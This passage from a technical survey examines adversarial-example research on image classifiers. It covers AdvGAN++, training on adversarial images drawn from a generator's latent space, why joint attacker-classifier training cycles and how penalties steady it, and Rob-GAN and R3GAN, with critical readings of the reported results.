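This design makes the attack more dependent on the target because, unlike AdvGAN, it must compute the classifier's features for every new image, even after training.

The idea came from evidence in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) that hidden features are easier to disturb than pixels. However, the same study found that robustness falls with depth "except for the last few layers", so it is unclear whether the last convolutional layer is a good choice. Mangla and colleagues did not compare it with other layers.

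Against undefended classifiers, they report a rise from 94.7% to 97.2% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, from 99.3% to 99.9% on a Wide ResNet, and from 97.9% to 98.4% on MNIST. The MNIST gain is probably smaller, because *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* lists AdvGAN's rate as 98.3% on what appears to be the same network and 97.9% on a different one.

The gains against defended classifiers look larger.

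| Classifier | Defence, as listed | AdvGAN | AdvGAN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | Iterative training | 13.5% | 27.3% |
| | Ensemble training | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Iterative training | 14.3% | 32.3% |
| | Ensemble training | 29.5% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Iterative training | 13.9% | 43.2% |
| | Ensemble training | 20.8% | 23.5% |

The labels of the two defences seem to be swapped, at least for AdvGAN. The original AdvGAN paper reports 12.6%, 29.5% and 20.8% for iterative training, but those figures are listed here under ensemble training. If only the AdvGAN column is affected, AdvGAN++'s gain on the ResNet under iterative training shrinks from 18 points to less than 3. AdvGAN++ remains ahead in every row under either reading, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

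A more basic problem is that the two attacks may not have changed images by the same amount. The AdvGAN tests had fixed budgets, but Mangla and colleagues give no numerical budget or measure of how large the changes were. A generator that redraws an image from a compressed description could easily alter it more than one that adds a small perturbation, and larger changes alone could explain the higher success rates. The paper also gives no error ranges or human ratings. As in the AdvGAN tests, the results against defended classifiers measure only transfer from an undefended network. The evidence does not establish that classifier features are a better input than the image.

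*Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition* (2021) later applied the AdvGAN++ design to face recognition. Its attacks performed about as well as an iterative attack and took much less time to generate. The discriminator was not needed to produce noise that people would not notice. Without it, the attack network was trained much like those of Baluja and Fischer.

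## Does training on latent-space adversarial images help?

Training on adversarial images from a generative model's latent space often makes a classifier more accurate on unaltered images. Combined with training on pixel perturbations, it can also improve resistance to attacks not used in training. On its own, it has usually given almost no protection against PGD.

### Moving the search from pixels to the code

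Ordinary adversarial training searches for a perturbation with one entry per pixel value. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, moved the inner maximisation to the latent code:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{n} \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(\theta,\ G(z_n+\zeta),\ y_n\big)$$

Here $z_n$ is the code for training image $x_n$, $G$ is the generator, and $\zeta$ is a change to the code, with no entry larger than $\eta$. The classifier trains on the resulting image with the original label $y_n$.

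Their latent codes had 10 entries, while their images of digits and clothes had 784 pixels. The attacker therefore searches over far fewer numbers, but has to compute each gradient through the generator as well as the classifier.

The method also needs a code for every real image, and a standard GAN has no network that produces one. Stutz and colleagues used a VAE-GAN, which adds an encoder that compresses an image into a code. The generator reconstructs the image from that code, and a discriminator compares the reconstructed images with real ones. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) instead searched separately for the code that best reproduced each image. Other methods avoid encoding by starting from random codes.

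Stutz and colleagues trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class to keep the labels correct. They also tried one model for all classes, with a smaller $\eta$, but some altered images still crossed into another class. Training on those images made the classifier slightly less accurate than ordinary training did.

### Ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues built a dataset called FONTS so they could study a manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. A known procedure draws every image, so the generator is perfect. They had to learn the manifold for three real datasets: EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and CelebA.

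They attacked FONTS classifiers with PGD and then looked for the on-manifold image closest to each adversarial example. The closest image was almost always the original, which means the attack had moved it off the manifold nearly at right angles. They found the same on EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold using each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

Their explanation is that a well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold near a training image. Moving along the manifold therefore barely changes the loss, so the gradient points away from the manifold.

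The right angle is weaker evidence for this explanation than it may seem. For a given letter and typeface, the FONTS manifold has six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, so even a random perturbation would have about 99% of its squared length outside those six dimensions. The experiment does show that PGD's perturbations are unlike the natural variation in the data.

### Accuracy on unaltered images

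Stutz and colleagues argue that misclassifying an on-manifold adversarial example is an ordinary generalisation error, because the data distribution could have produced that example. If so, anything that improves generalisation should make such errors rarer. They trained classifiers on training sets of 250 to 40,000 images and plotted three measures, which changed as follows.

| Change to training | Errors on unaltered images | Successful latent attacks | Successful PGD attacks |
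|---|---|---|---|
| More training images | Fewer | Fewer | About the same |
| Latent-space adversarial training | Fewer, if the generative model is good | Fewer | About the same |

The first two measures fell together most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST. PGD's success rate hardly depended on test error, and for fully connected networks it stayed near 100% however accurate the classifier became. Pixel-space adversarial training made PGD less successful, but on FONTS it needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images as ordinary training to reach the same accuracy.

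Lin and colleagues tested larger and more varied images. They trained StyleGAN, an earlier version of StyleGAN2, on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. They replaced every photograph with the closest image StyleGAN could produce, so every image in the new dataset lies exactly on a known manifold.

Their combined method, dual manifold adversarial training, adds the pixel-space and latent-space losses:

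$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon} L\big(\theta, G(w_i)+\delta, y_i\big) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty<\eta} L\big(\theta, G(w_i+\lambda), y_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $w_i$ is StyleGAN's code for image $i$, $\varepsilon$ is 4/255 and $\eta$ is 0.02. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 after each kind of training.

| Training | Unaltered | 50-step PGD | 50-step latent attack |
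|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Pixels only, five steps | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Latent only, one step | 80.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Latent only, five steps | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| Both, five steps each | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Latent-only training raised accuracy on unaltered images by three to six points. The one-step version was more accurate on these images, while the five-step version resisted more latent attacks, so the results don't support treating on-manifold robustness and generalisation as the same thing. Test accuracy measures average performance, whereas a latent attack searches for the worst image near each test image. Accuracy and robustness to latent attacks often improve together, but one can improve at the expense of the other.

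*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports smaller gains with a method that starts from random codes. StyleGAN's style inputs control broad features such as viewpoint and colour, and its noise inputs control fine detail. The attack adjusts these inputs in small steps until the classifier makes a mistake. It adjusts the inputs to a few layers of the generator at a time, so that the classifier trains on both coarse and fine changes.

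The method doesn't limit how much an image may change. To keep unrealistic images out of training, Poursaeed and colleagues instead discarded any image that hadn't fooled the classifier after ten steps. Three people labelled each of 4,800 adversarial images, and their majority vote matched the intended class 99.2% of the time.

Training on equal numbers of real and adversarial images raised accuracy from 88.9% to 89.5% on ten LSUN scene classes, from 95.7% to 96.2% on high-resolution CelebA faces, and from 96.1% to 96.5% on CIFAR-10. The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on unaltered StyleGAN images, so some of the gain may come from the extra training data rather than the attack.

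Poursaeed and colleagues also trained classifiers on images generated by Song and colleagues' latent search. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 99.5% to 98.2% on MNIST, from 97.8% to 96.4% on SVHN and from 98.0% to 96.9% on CelebA. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the drops to poor image quality, which is consistent with the human ratings of the generated images.

### Small pixel perturbations

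A classifier can be perfectly robust on the manifold and still fail just outside it. Suppose each input has two features and the second is always zero in the data. A perfect generator turns the code $z$ into the point $(z, 0)$. The input (1, 0) belongs to the positive class, and a classifier with weights (1, 3) gives it a score of 1.

- A latent attack that can change $z$ by 0.5 lowers the score to 0.5, and the classifier is still right.
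- A pixel attack with the same budget can change both features. It lowers the score to 1 − 0.5 × (1 + 3) = −1, and the classifier is wrong.

Latent-space training cannot correct this. The second feature is zero in every image the generator makes, so the loss doesn't depend on the second weight, and training never changes it.

The same thing happened in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Classifiers trained only on latent-space adversarial images were at most 0.3% accurate under PGD, although the generator covered the dataset exactly. Adding pixel-space adversarial training restored most of the protection. The combined method was one percentage point less accurate than pixel-only training under PGD, and 2.1 points less accurate when the classifier had to label an image correctly under all three of FGSM, PGD and another gradient attack.

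The loss was larger when they used TRADES instead of standard adversarial training. Adding the latent attack lowered PGD accuracy from 46.1% to 42.6% and raised accuracy on unaltered images from 69.9% to 73.2%.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, used a latent search to improve robustness to small perturbations. Their attack looks for two codes whose images are nearly the same but receive different predictions:

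$$\max_{z,z'} L\big(f(G(z)),\, f(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z)-G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta+2\varepsilon$$

The loss compares the two predictions with each other, so the search needs neither a real image nor a label. Here $\varepsilon$ is the pixel budget, and $\eta$ is the largest distance between a real image and the closest image the generator can produce.

The limit $2\eta+2\varepsilon$ comes from adding up distances. A real image is within $\eta$ of some generated image. A perturbed copy is within $\varepsilon$ of the real image, and so within $\eta+\varepsilon$ of that generated image. The generated images closest to the original and to the copy are therefore at most $\eta+\varepsilon+(\eta+\varepsilon)$ apart.

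Jalal and colleagues conclude that protecting all such pairs also protects real images. That conclusion follows only if the system replaces each input with the closest generated image before classifying it. A classifier that receives the perturbed image directly can still fail, as in the two-feature example.

Their MNIST experiment did classify images directly, but it also included PGD training. They started with a PGD-trained classifier, took one gradient step to make its predictions agree on 50 pairs, and resumed PGD training for five epochs. They repeated this about ten times. The table shows accuracy under 40-step PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget.

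| Training | Budget 1.5 | Budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.9% | 76.1% |
| TRADES | 91.9% | 69.6% |
| PGD and generated pairs | 96.3% | 95.2% |

This is a large gain from about ten gradient steps on 500 pairs. Jalal and colleagues suggest that training on the pairs pushes the classifier out of a local minimum, and that PGD training then finds a better one. If so, a random change to the weights might work as well, but they don't report testing this.

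The small drop at the larger budget also needs checking. It could mean that the classifier is very robust, or that PGD has become bad at finding inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The comparison used only PGD with 40 and 100 steps, so it can't show which explanation is right.

The result isn't direct evidence for GANs either, because the generator was a variational autoencoder, which has no discriminator. With too many pairs, the classifier overfitted to flaws in the generated images and could end up doing no better than chance on real digits.

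Jalal and colleagues used a GAN for CelebA. Training on latent-space adversarial images reduced the share of valid pairs with conflicting predictions from 57% to 22%, and the classifier kept its 97% accuracy on unaltered faces. In a system that first replaced each face with the closest generated one, training raised accuracy under PGD with $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 from 70% to 84%. However, Jalal and colleagues also defeated Defense-GAN, which uses the same kind of protection, so the PGD result may overstate the system's robustness.

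Latent-only training usually fails, but the method of Poursaeed and colleagues is an exception. Without training on pixel perturbations, their LSUN classifier was 39.4% accurate under PGD, compared with 56.7% after PGD training. One possible reason is that their attack also changes StyleGAN's noise inputs, which affect fine detail throughout the image, whereas Lin and colleagues changed only the style code. The two papers' PGD tests may also have differed in strength.

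### Attacks that were absent from training

Latent-space training has a clearer advantage against other kinds of attack. Lin and colleagues tested their classifiers on seven attacks they hadn't used in training. Some add fog or snow patterns chosen to cause mistakes, while others distort the image's shape or exploit JPEG compression. The table shows accuracy on the StyleGAN versions of the photographs.

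| Attack | Pixels only | Latent only, five steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 19.8% | 22.4% | 31.8% |
| Snow | 46.4% | 28.4% | 51.2% |
| Elastic distortion | 50.3% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Gabor noise | 50.4% | 5.2% | 51.6% |
| JPEG | 10.2% | 0.5% | 14.3% |
| $\ell_2$ perturbation | 42.0% | 5.9% | 51.4% |
| $\ell_1$ perturbation | 21.2% | 14.7% | 29.7% |

Combined training did best in every row, averaging 40.9%, compared with 34.3% for pixel-only and 18.0% for latent-only training. Part of its lead over pixel-only training comes from being nearly five points more accurate before any attack. The combined method also runs two attacks per update, and Lin and colleagues didn't compare it with pixel-only training that uses the same computation.

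With TRADES, combined training again did much better on fog, JPEG and $\ell_2$ perturbations, but about one point worse on snow and Gabor noise, so the benefit depends on the attack.

Poursaeed and colleagues compared their method with training on particular kinds of attack. Spatial attacks shift parts of the image, recolouring attacks change its colours, and perceptual attacks limit the change in a neural network's internal features instead of in the pixels. AdvProp trains on PGD examples but uses separate normalisation layers for unaltered and adversarial images.

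| Training | Unaltered | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN images | 89.5% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| AdvProp | 89.4% | 57.6% | 6.0% | 38.5% | 3.5% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

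Most methods mainly protected against the attack they trained on. Training on StyleGAN images gave broader protection, although it was never the best defence against any single attack.

Perceptual training gave similar protection against most of the attacks without a GAN. Its accuracy was within about 1.5 points of StyleGAN training's under PGD, spatial and perceptual attacks, but ten points lower under recolouring. Its main drawback was that its accuracy on unaltered images was 17 points lower. AdvProp nearly matched StyleGAN training on unaltered images and did much better under PGD. The argument for using the GAN is that it combines high accuracy on unaltered images with protection against a broad range of attacks.

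Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, obtained much less from a more flexible attack. They used StyleGAN-XL, which generates images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their method has two stages:

1. Find the code whose image best matches a real photograph.
2. Keep that code fixed and adjust the generator's weights until the classifier makes a mistake or the image has changed too much. Other loss terms keep the result close to the photograph and realistic to StyleGAN-XL's discriminators.

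Adjusting the generator's weights allows changes that no latent code could produce, such as removing an insect's eye or the text on an airship. The attack lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.1% to 57.7%. Christensen and colleagues then altered 50,000 training images in this way and fine-tuned the classifier on them.

Accuracy under new attacks of the same kind rose to 60.2%. Accuracy under PGD rose from 2.4% to 2.5%, and under a third attack from 0.7% to 1.0%. With 3,000 test images, each of the larger figures could vary by about one percentage point by chance, so even the main gain is modest.

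Altering the images was also slow. At about five minutes each, 50,000 images would take one processor roughly 174 days, although the work can run in parallel.

### Natural shift

Lin and colleagues also tested their classifiers on the original photographs instead of StyleGAN's versions. Accuracy was 67.2% with ordinary training, 71.1% with pixel-only training and 74.7% with combined training. One-step latent training did best, at 79.2%, less than two percentage points below its accuracy on StyleGAN images.

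All these classifiers were trained on StyleGAN images. Latent-space training improved their performance on real photographs, but someone who already has the photographs could train on them instead. Lin and colleagues don't report results for a classifier trained that way, so the experiment doesn't show that latent-space training beats ordinary training on real data.

On the attacked photographs, combined training kept most of its advantage over pixel-only training. Its accuracy was 36.3% under fog, compared with 23.3% for pixel-only training, and 48.4% under $\ell_2$ perturbations, compared with 39.7%. Under PGD, it was 2.7 points less accurate. The $\ell_1$ results for all four adversarially trained classifiers match those on StyleGAN images to a hundredth of a point, which suggests a copying error.

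Poursaeed and colleagues studied a more realistic shift by training a classifier to distinguish cats from cars on LSUN and testing it on ImageNet. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet and from 94.2% to 94.7% on LSUN. The accuracy gap between the two datasets shrank by only 0.1 points, so nearly all the improvement on ImageNet can be explained by better overall accuracy. Robey and colleagues obtained much larger gains, but their generator learned from images of the specific change, such as snow.

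### Would a better generator help?

The gains may be limited because GANs don't cover all the variation in real images. The evidence supports this explanation for accuracy on unaltered images. Stutz and colleagues measured a large gain on FONTS, a smaller one on EMNIST and almost none on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GAN modeled the data less well. The gain was also smaller on CelebA, for the same reason.

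They then replaced the VAE-GAN with known transformations. The attacker could shift, shear, scale or rotate each image, using six numbers in total. This restored the gain on Fashion-MNIST and did better than random transformations. The VAE-GAN evidently did not capture some useful variation. A GAN may be unnecessary where a practitioner can write down such changes.

Adversarial images also need to keep their correct labels, because variety doesn't help if most of the labels are wrong. Christensen and colleagues applied Lin and colleagues' latent attack to StyleGAN-XL and asked people to label the results. The labelers chose the original class for only 12.5% of these images, compared with 95% of real photographs and 90% of the images from adversarial pivotal tuning. However, the study used just 40 photographs and came from the developers of a competing method.

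Latent-space training failed to protect against PGD even on FONTS, where the generator was perfect, and on Lin and colleagues' dataset, where the manifold was exact, so gaps in the generator's coverage cannot explain the failure. Even a perfect generator would never produce the noise-like images that PGD creates.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe the size of the region that is left out. For each class, they consider every possible input to which a network gives a probability above 0.9. They estimate how many dimensions this region has from the variances $\lambda_j$ of sampled images along different directions:

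$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the variance is spread equally over ten directions and is zero in the rest, $d$ is 10. For natural CIFAR-10 images of one class, $d$ is about 10, or about 20 by another estimation method. For the region that an ordinary Wide ResNet assigns to one class, $d$ is about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. This difference is called "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

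Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a region fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to every class. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy. Even the most robust networks had regions with far more dimensions than the set of natural images.

This fits the failure of latent-only training. The generator varies images along relatively few directions, so training on its output does little to directly constrain the classifier along the thousands of others. Pixel-space training does constrain the classifier along those other directions, but only within a small distance of each image.

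The measurements don't establish that high dimension causes the vulnerability. The sampling procedure starts from random noise, which already varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and changes it until the network is confident. If a small change is enough, the samples remain almost as varied as the noise. A high $d$ may therefore partly reflect the fact that small changes can fool the network.

Salvatore and colleagues also calculate distances in a simplified model where each class region is an ellipsoid. The expected squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 when the region has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072, which supports the claim that larger regions are closer. But a perturbation budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of only about 3, so the model does not explain why the small perturbations used in practice succeed.

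## Why joint training becomes unstable, and what steadies it

An attack generator and a classifier that train together can circle a solution without reaching it, because every update to one network changes the best response of the other. A game with only two numbers shows the problem:

$$\min_x \max_y\; xy$$

Here $x$ stands for the classifier's weights and $y$ for the generator's. The solution is (0, 0), where changing only one of the numbers gains nothing. The slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction, so a simultaneous gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

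$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the point (1, 0) moves to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). Squaring the two equations and adding them shows what happens to the distance from the solution:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Each step multiplies the distance by √1.01, or about 1.005. After 100 steps, the point has circled the solution about 1.6 times and is 1.64 times as far from it as at the start.

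A smaller step slows the outward drift but doesn't reverse it. Jiang and colleagues use the same game with a step of 0.0001 and describe the path as a circle. By the formula above, one trip around takes about 63,000 steps and increases the distance by 0.03%. If we update $x$ and $y$ alternately instead of simultaneously, $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ stays constant. The point then follows an ellipse around the solution and never gets closer on average.

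### Four failures and how to check for them

Cycling is one of four common failures in joint training. Each leaves the classifier without practice against some attacks.

| Failure | Symptom | Check | Attacks that training misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Both networks' losses keep rising and falling | Test the classifier against saved copies of earlier generators | Those that the generator has stopped using |
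| Mode collapse | Outputs look alike for different images or latent codes | Measure the distance between outputs, or count the kinds of output | Every kind that the generator no longer produces |
| Classifier overpowers the generator | Attack success drops early and stays low | Freeze the classifier and train the generator for longer | Stronger attacks that the generator had no time to learn |
| Generator stops learning | Attack success is low and the generator's gradient is near zero | Train a new generator from random weights, and also run PGD | Any that the generator's stuck weights cannot produce |

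Suppose brightening or darkening a road sign can make the classifier fail. The generator brightens every sign until the classifier adapts, then switches to darkening. While the classifier adapts to dark signs, it no longer trains on bright ones and may become vulnerable to them again. Its robustness then depends on when training stops.

Mode collapse is harder to notice in an attack generator than in an image generator. A single pattern added to every image may fool the current classifier most of the time, so a high success rate doesn't rule out collapse. Collapse may not be an optimisation error, because an ordinary attack loss rewards the generator for fooling the classifier but not for varying its perturbations. The classifier then learns to resist that one pattern but isn't trained against others.

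Wang and Yu found that the classifier tended to overpower the generator when both networks were updated at the same time. The generator could seem unable to improve, even though further gradient steps made it stronger. Low attack success during training can therefore mean either a robust classifier or a weak generator.

Further steps don't help if the generator's gradient has vanished, as can happen when its tanh outputs are near their limits. A new generator starts with different weights, and PGD doesn't depend on a generator, so both can expose weaknesses in the classifier that the stuck generator misses.

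### Penalising the generator's gradient

To reduce cycling, Wang and Yu add Hamm and Mehra's penalty to the classifier's loss. The penalty equals $\frac{\gamma}{2}$ times the squared norm of the generator's gradient, with $\gamma = 0.01$.

In the $xy$ game, the slope with respect to $y$ is $x$, so the player controlling $x$ now minimises $xy + \frac{\gamma}{2}x^2$. Its update becomes

$$x' = x - \eta(y + \gamma x)$$

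The expression $y+\gamma x$ is the value $y$ would have after another step of size $\gamma$. Using this predicted value to update $x$ reduces the delay that causes the circling.

The size of the effect follows from writing the two simultaneous updates as a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\eta\gamma & -\eta \\ \eta & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}$$

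The determinant of the update matrix is $1-\eta\gamma+\eta^2$. When $\gamma < 2$, the point spirals, and its distance from the solution changes by an average factor of $\sqrt{1-\eta\gamma+\eta^2}$ per step. The $\eta^2$ term pushes the point outward and the $\eta\gamma$ term pulls it inward, so the point approaches the solution if $\gamma > \eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, 100 steps reduce the distance to about 1% of its starting value.

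If $x$ and $y$ take turns, the determinant is $1-\eta\gamma$, and even a small penalty moves the point toward the equilibrium. In this game, a penalty weight of 0.01 reduces the distance to the equilibrium by only about 5% in 100 rounds. The effect can be stronger in a real network. In the game $cxy$, for example, the damping term is $\eta\gamma c^2$, which grows with the square of the interaction strength $c$.

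Computing the penalty's gradient exactly requires second derivatives. Wang and Yu found it faster to compute the classifier's gradient twice, once at the generator's current weights and once after moving them a tenth of a normal gradient step. They used the difference between the two gradients to estimate the penalty's gradient.

The generator's gradient is zero at a true solution, so the gradient penalty doesn't move the solution. But the gradient is also zero when the generator is stuck, so the classifier can lower the penalty by making the gradient vanish, without becoming robust to other attacks. Hamm and Mehra's MNIST results suggest that the penalty can still help, since it greatly reduced errors under newly trained attack networks at the largest budget they tested.

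### Giving the generator more steps or a different learning rate

The penalty addresses cycling, but the classifier may still learn faster than the generator. Wang and Yu try to correct this by taking five generator steps per classifier update. All five use the same batch, so the generator can learn strong perturbations for the images the classifier is about to train on.

Repeated steps don't prevent cycling in the $xy$ game. The slope with respect to $y$ stays at $x$ while $x$ is fixed, so five steps of 0.1 have the same effect as one step of 0.5. Repeated steps also didn't fully correct the imbalance in practice, since a newly trained generator could still fool the finished CIFAR-10 classifier on many images.

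Another option is to use different learning rates, which Jiang and colleagues borrowed from GAN training. This alone doesn't solve the $xy$ game either. With simultaneous updates, the determinant is $1+\eta_x\eta_y$, which is above 1 for any positive rates. Different rates can help when $y$ has a best value for each $x$, as in

$$\min_x\max_y\; xy - 0.025y^2$$

For a fixed $x$, the best choice is $y=20x$. The point spirals outward when both learning rates are 0.1, but inward when the rate for $x$ is lowered to 0.01. The more slowly $x$ moves, the more closely $y$ can follow its best value. When $y=20x$, the objective is $10x^2$, which ordinary gradient descent can minimise without circling.

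Jiang and colleagues train the classifier with stochastic gradient descent, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten after 30, 60 and 90 epochs. They train the attacker with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight, at a constant rate of 0.001. The starting rates aren't directly comparable because the optimisers differ, but the classifier's rate falls to a thousandth of its starting value while the attacker's stays the same. This gives the attacker more time to adapt between significant changes to the classifier.

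A faster generator isn't always necessary. The generators used by Lee and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues learned slowly or updated rarely, but received the classifier's current gradient as an input.

The attacker's architecture also affects stability. When Jiang and colleagues used a lower-resolution attacker, the time per epoch fell from 620 to 480 seconds, but training became less stable, perhaps because the attacker lost information about the image. Passing the original input directly to the last layer restored stability, but the resulting classifiers were still less robust than those trained with the full-size attacker.

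### Training against an attack algorithm

Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, replace the rival network with an algorithm. Before each update to $x$, the algorithm chooses a new starting value for $y$ and improves it with a fixed number of gradient steps. If $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the result, training minimises

$$f\big(x, \mathcal{A}(x)\big)$$

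In the $xy$ game, suppose the algorithm resets $y$ to 0 each round, then takes ten gradient ascent steps on $y$ with step size 0.1. The slope in $y$ stays at $x$, so $y$ ends at $x$. The objective is then $x^2$, and gradient descent on $x$ goes straight to zero. There is no cycle because $y$ does not depend on earlier values of $x$.

Standard adversarial training holds the attack constant when it updates the classifier. In this example, the slope would be $y$, which equals $x$, and a step of 0.1 would multiply $x$ by 0.9. Fiez and colleagues instead differentiate through the attack algorithm, which accounts for how changing $x$ changes $y$. The slope becomes $2x$, and the same step multiplies $x$ by 0.8. When the inner maximisation is nearly complete, the two gradients are usually almost the same, as Danskin's theorem suggests. The difference matters more when the attack stops early.

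Fiez and colleagues tested this on a GAN with one generator weight and one discriminator weight. Ordinary simultaneous and alternating training both cycled. When they reset the discriminator's weight to near zero and trained it for ten steps before each generator update, the generator converged to the correct value. It converged faster when they also differentiated through those steps.

The restarts don't help if the algorithm is too weak. When the discriminator's starting values ranged from −0.5 to 1, the generator ended at the wrong value even with 100 discriminator steps, but reached the right one with 1,000. Starting values in this range average 0.25, and the discriminator needed more than 100 steps to overcome that bias.

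The method also learned a two-dimensional distribution with eight clusters in all ten runs. Replacing the discriminator's gradient ascent with Adam reduced the number of successful runs to seven. On MNIST, differentiating through a ten-step attack made a classifier more robust than standard adversarial training with the same attack.

The theory guarantees nearly steady progress towards an approximate stationary point, where small changes to $x$ barely improve the objective. This rules out cycles, but it doesn't show that the classifier is robust to attacks other than the chosen algorithm. The proof requires the objective and the algorithm to be smooth. PGD isn't smooth, because projecting a perturbation back into its budget creates kinks.

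For example, let $y$ start at 0 in the $xy$ game, take one step of 0.5, and then clip the result to at most 1. For positive $x$, the objective is $0.5x^2$ up to $x=2$ and $x$ after that, so its slope drops abruptly from 2 to 1 at $x=2$. Fiez and colleagues therefore used gradient ascent without projection in the MNIST experiment, so the attack had no strict perturbation budget.

Restarting the attack removes one source of instability, but it loses what a trained generator would retain from earlier batches and requires as many sequential gradient computations as PGD.

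### Making the discriminator robust

Adversarial training can also help a GAN learn to generate images. *Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018) combines a generator, a discriminator and PGD. The discriminator predicts whether an image is real and which class it belongs to. PGD perturbs the real images before the discriminator trains on them, while the generator produces additional images from random codes.

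Liu and Hsieh argue that a fragile discriminator slows the generator's training. If tiny changes to a generated image can make the discriminator classify it as real, the generator can fool the discriminator with those changes instead of making the image more realistic. The discriminator then learns to reject those changes, the generator finds others, and the images barely improve.

They support this with a bound. Let $L_D$ limit how quickly the discriminator's output can change with the image, and let $L_G$ limit how quickly the image can change with the generator's weights $w$. Moving the discriminator's output from 0 to 1 then requires a weight change of at least

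$$\|\Delta w\| \ge \frac{1}{L_D L_G}$$

With $L_G=1$, the generator must change by at least 0.01 if $L_D=100$, but by at least 0.5 if $L_D=2$. A robust discriminator, which has a smaller $L_D$, therefore forces a larger change. A larger change isn't necessarily a better one, so the bound doesn't prove that training will converge faster.

Liu and Hsieh report that adding PGD made GAN training converge three to seven times faster. They compared their full method, Rob-GAN, with SN-GAN, an established GAN that limits the discriminator's slope by normalising its weights. On 143 ImageNet classes, Rob-GAN overtook SN-GAN's Inception Score within 25 epochs for images 64 pixels wide and within 50 epochs for images 128 pixels wide. Counting epochs overstates the speedup, because PGD adds computation to every epoch. Rob-GAN also changed the classification loss, which improved the images independently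 of PGD.

Liu and Hsieh found that adversarial training kept the loss gradient small around training images, while the gradient around test images kept growing. They expected the generated images to help the classifier too, by filling some of the gaps between training examples. A ResNet-18 trained further on both real and generated images reached 36.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong PGD attack, compared with 29.6% for ordinary PGD training.

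On the smaller ImageNet images, Rob-GAN raised accuracy from 20.1% to 32.4% without an attack and from 8.3% to 13.7% at the largest attack budget tested. Both classifiers kept about 42% of their original accuracy at that budget, so the gain may come mostly from better classification in general rather than greater resistance to attacks.

In Rob-GAN, PGD still creates the perturbations and the GAN provides more images to perturb, so these results don't show that a GAN can replace PGD.

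### R3GAN and more stable image generation

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) disputes the common view that GANs are inherently hard to train. Its model, R3GAN, combines a different loss with two penalties on the discriminator's slope.

An ordinary discriminator scores real and generated images separately. If one boundary separates all the real images from all the generated ones, the generator can succeed by moving its images just across that boundary, even if they all end up near the same kind of real image. R3GAN instead compares each generated image with a real one. With a higher score meaning "more realistic", the discriminator minimises

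$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-(D(x)-D(G(z)))}\big)\Big]$$

and the generator tries to raise it. If the real image scores 2 and the generated one scores 0, the loss is 0.13. If their scores are equal, it is 0.69. Comparing the two images gives the discriminator a separate boundary around each real image, which makes it harder for the generator to ignore whole groups of them. The idea comes from *The relativistic discriminator* (2018), which showed how to apply it to almost any GAN.

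This loss alone doesn't guarantee convergence. R3GAN therefore adds

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2$$

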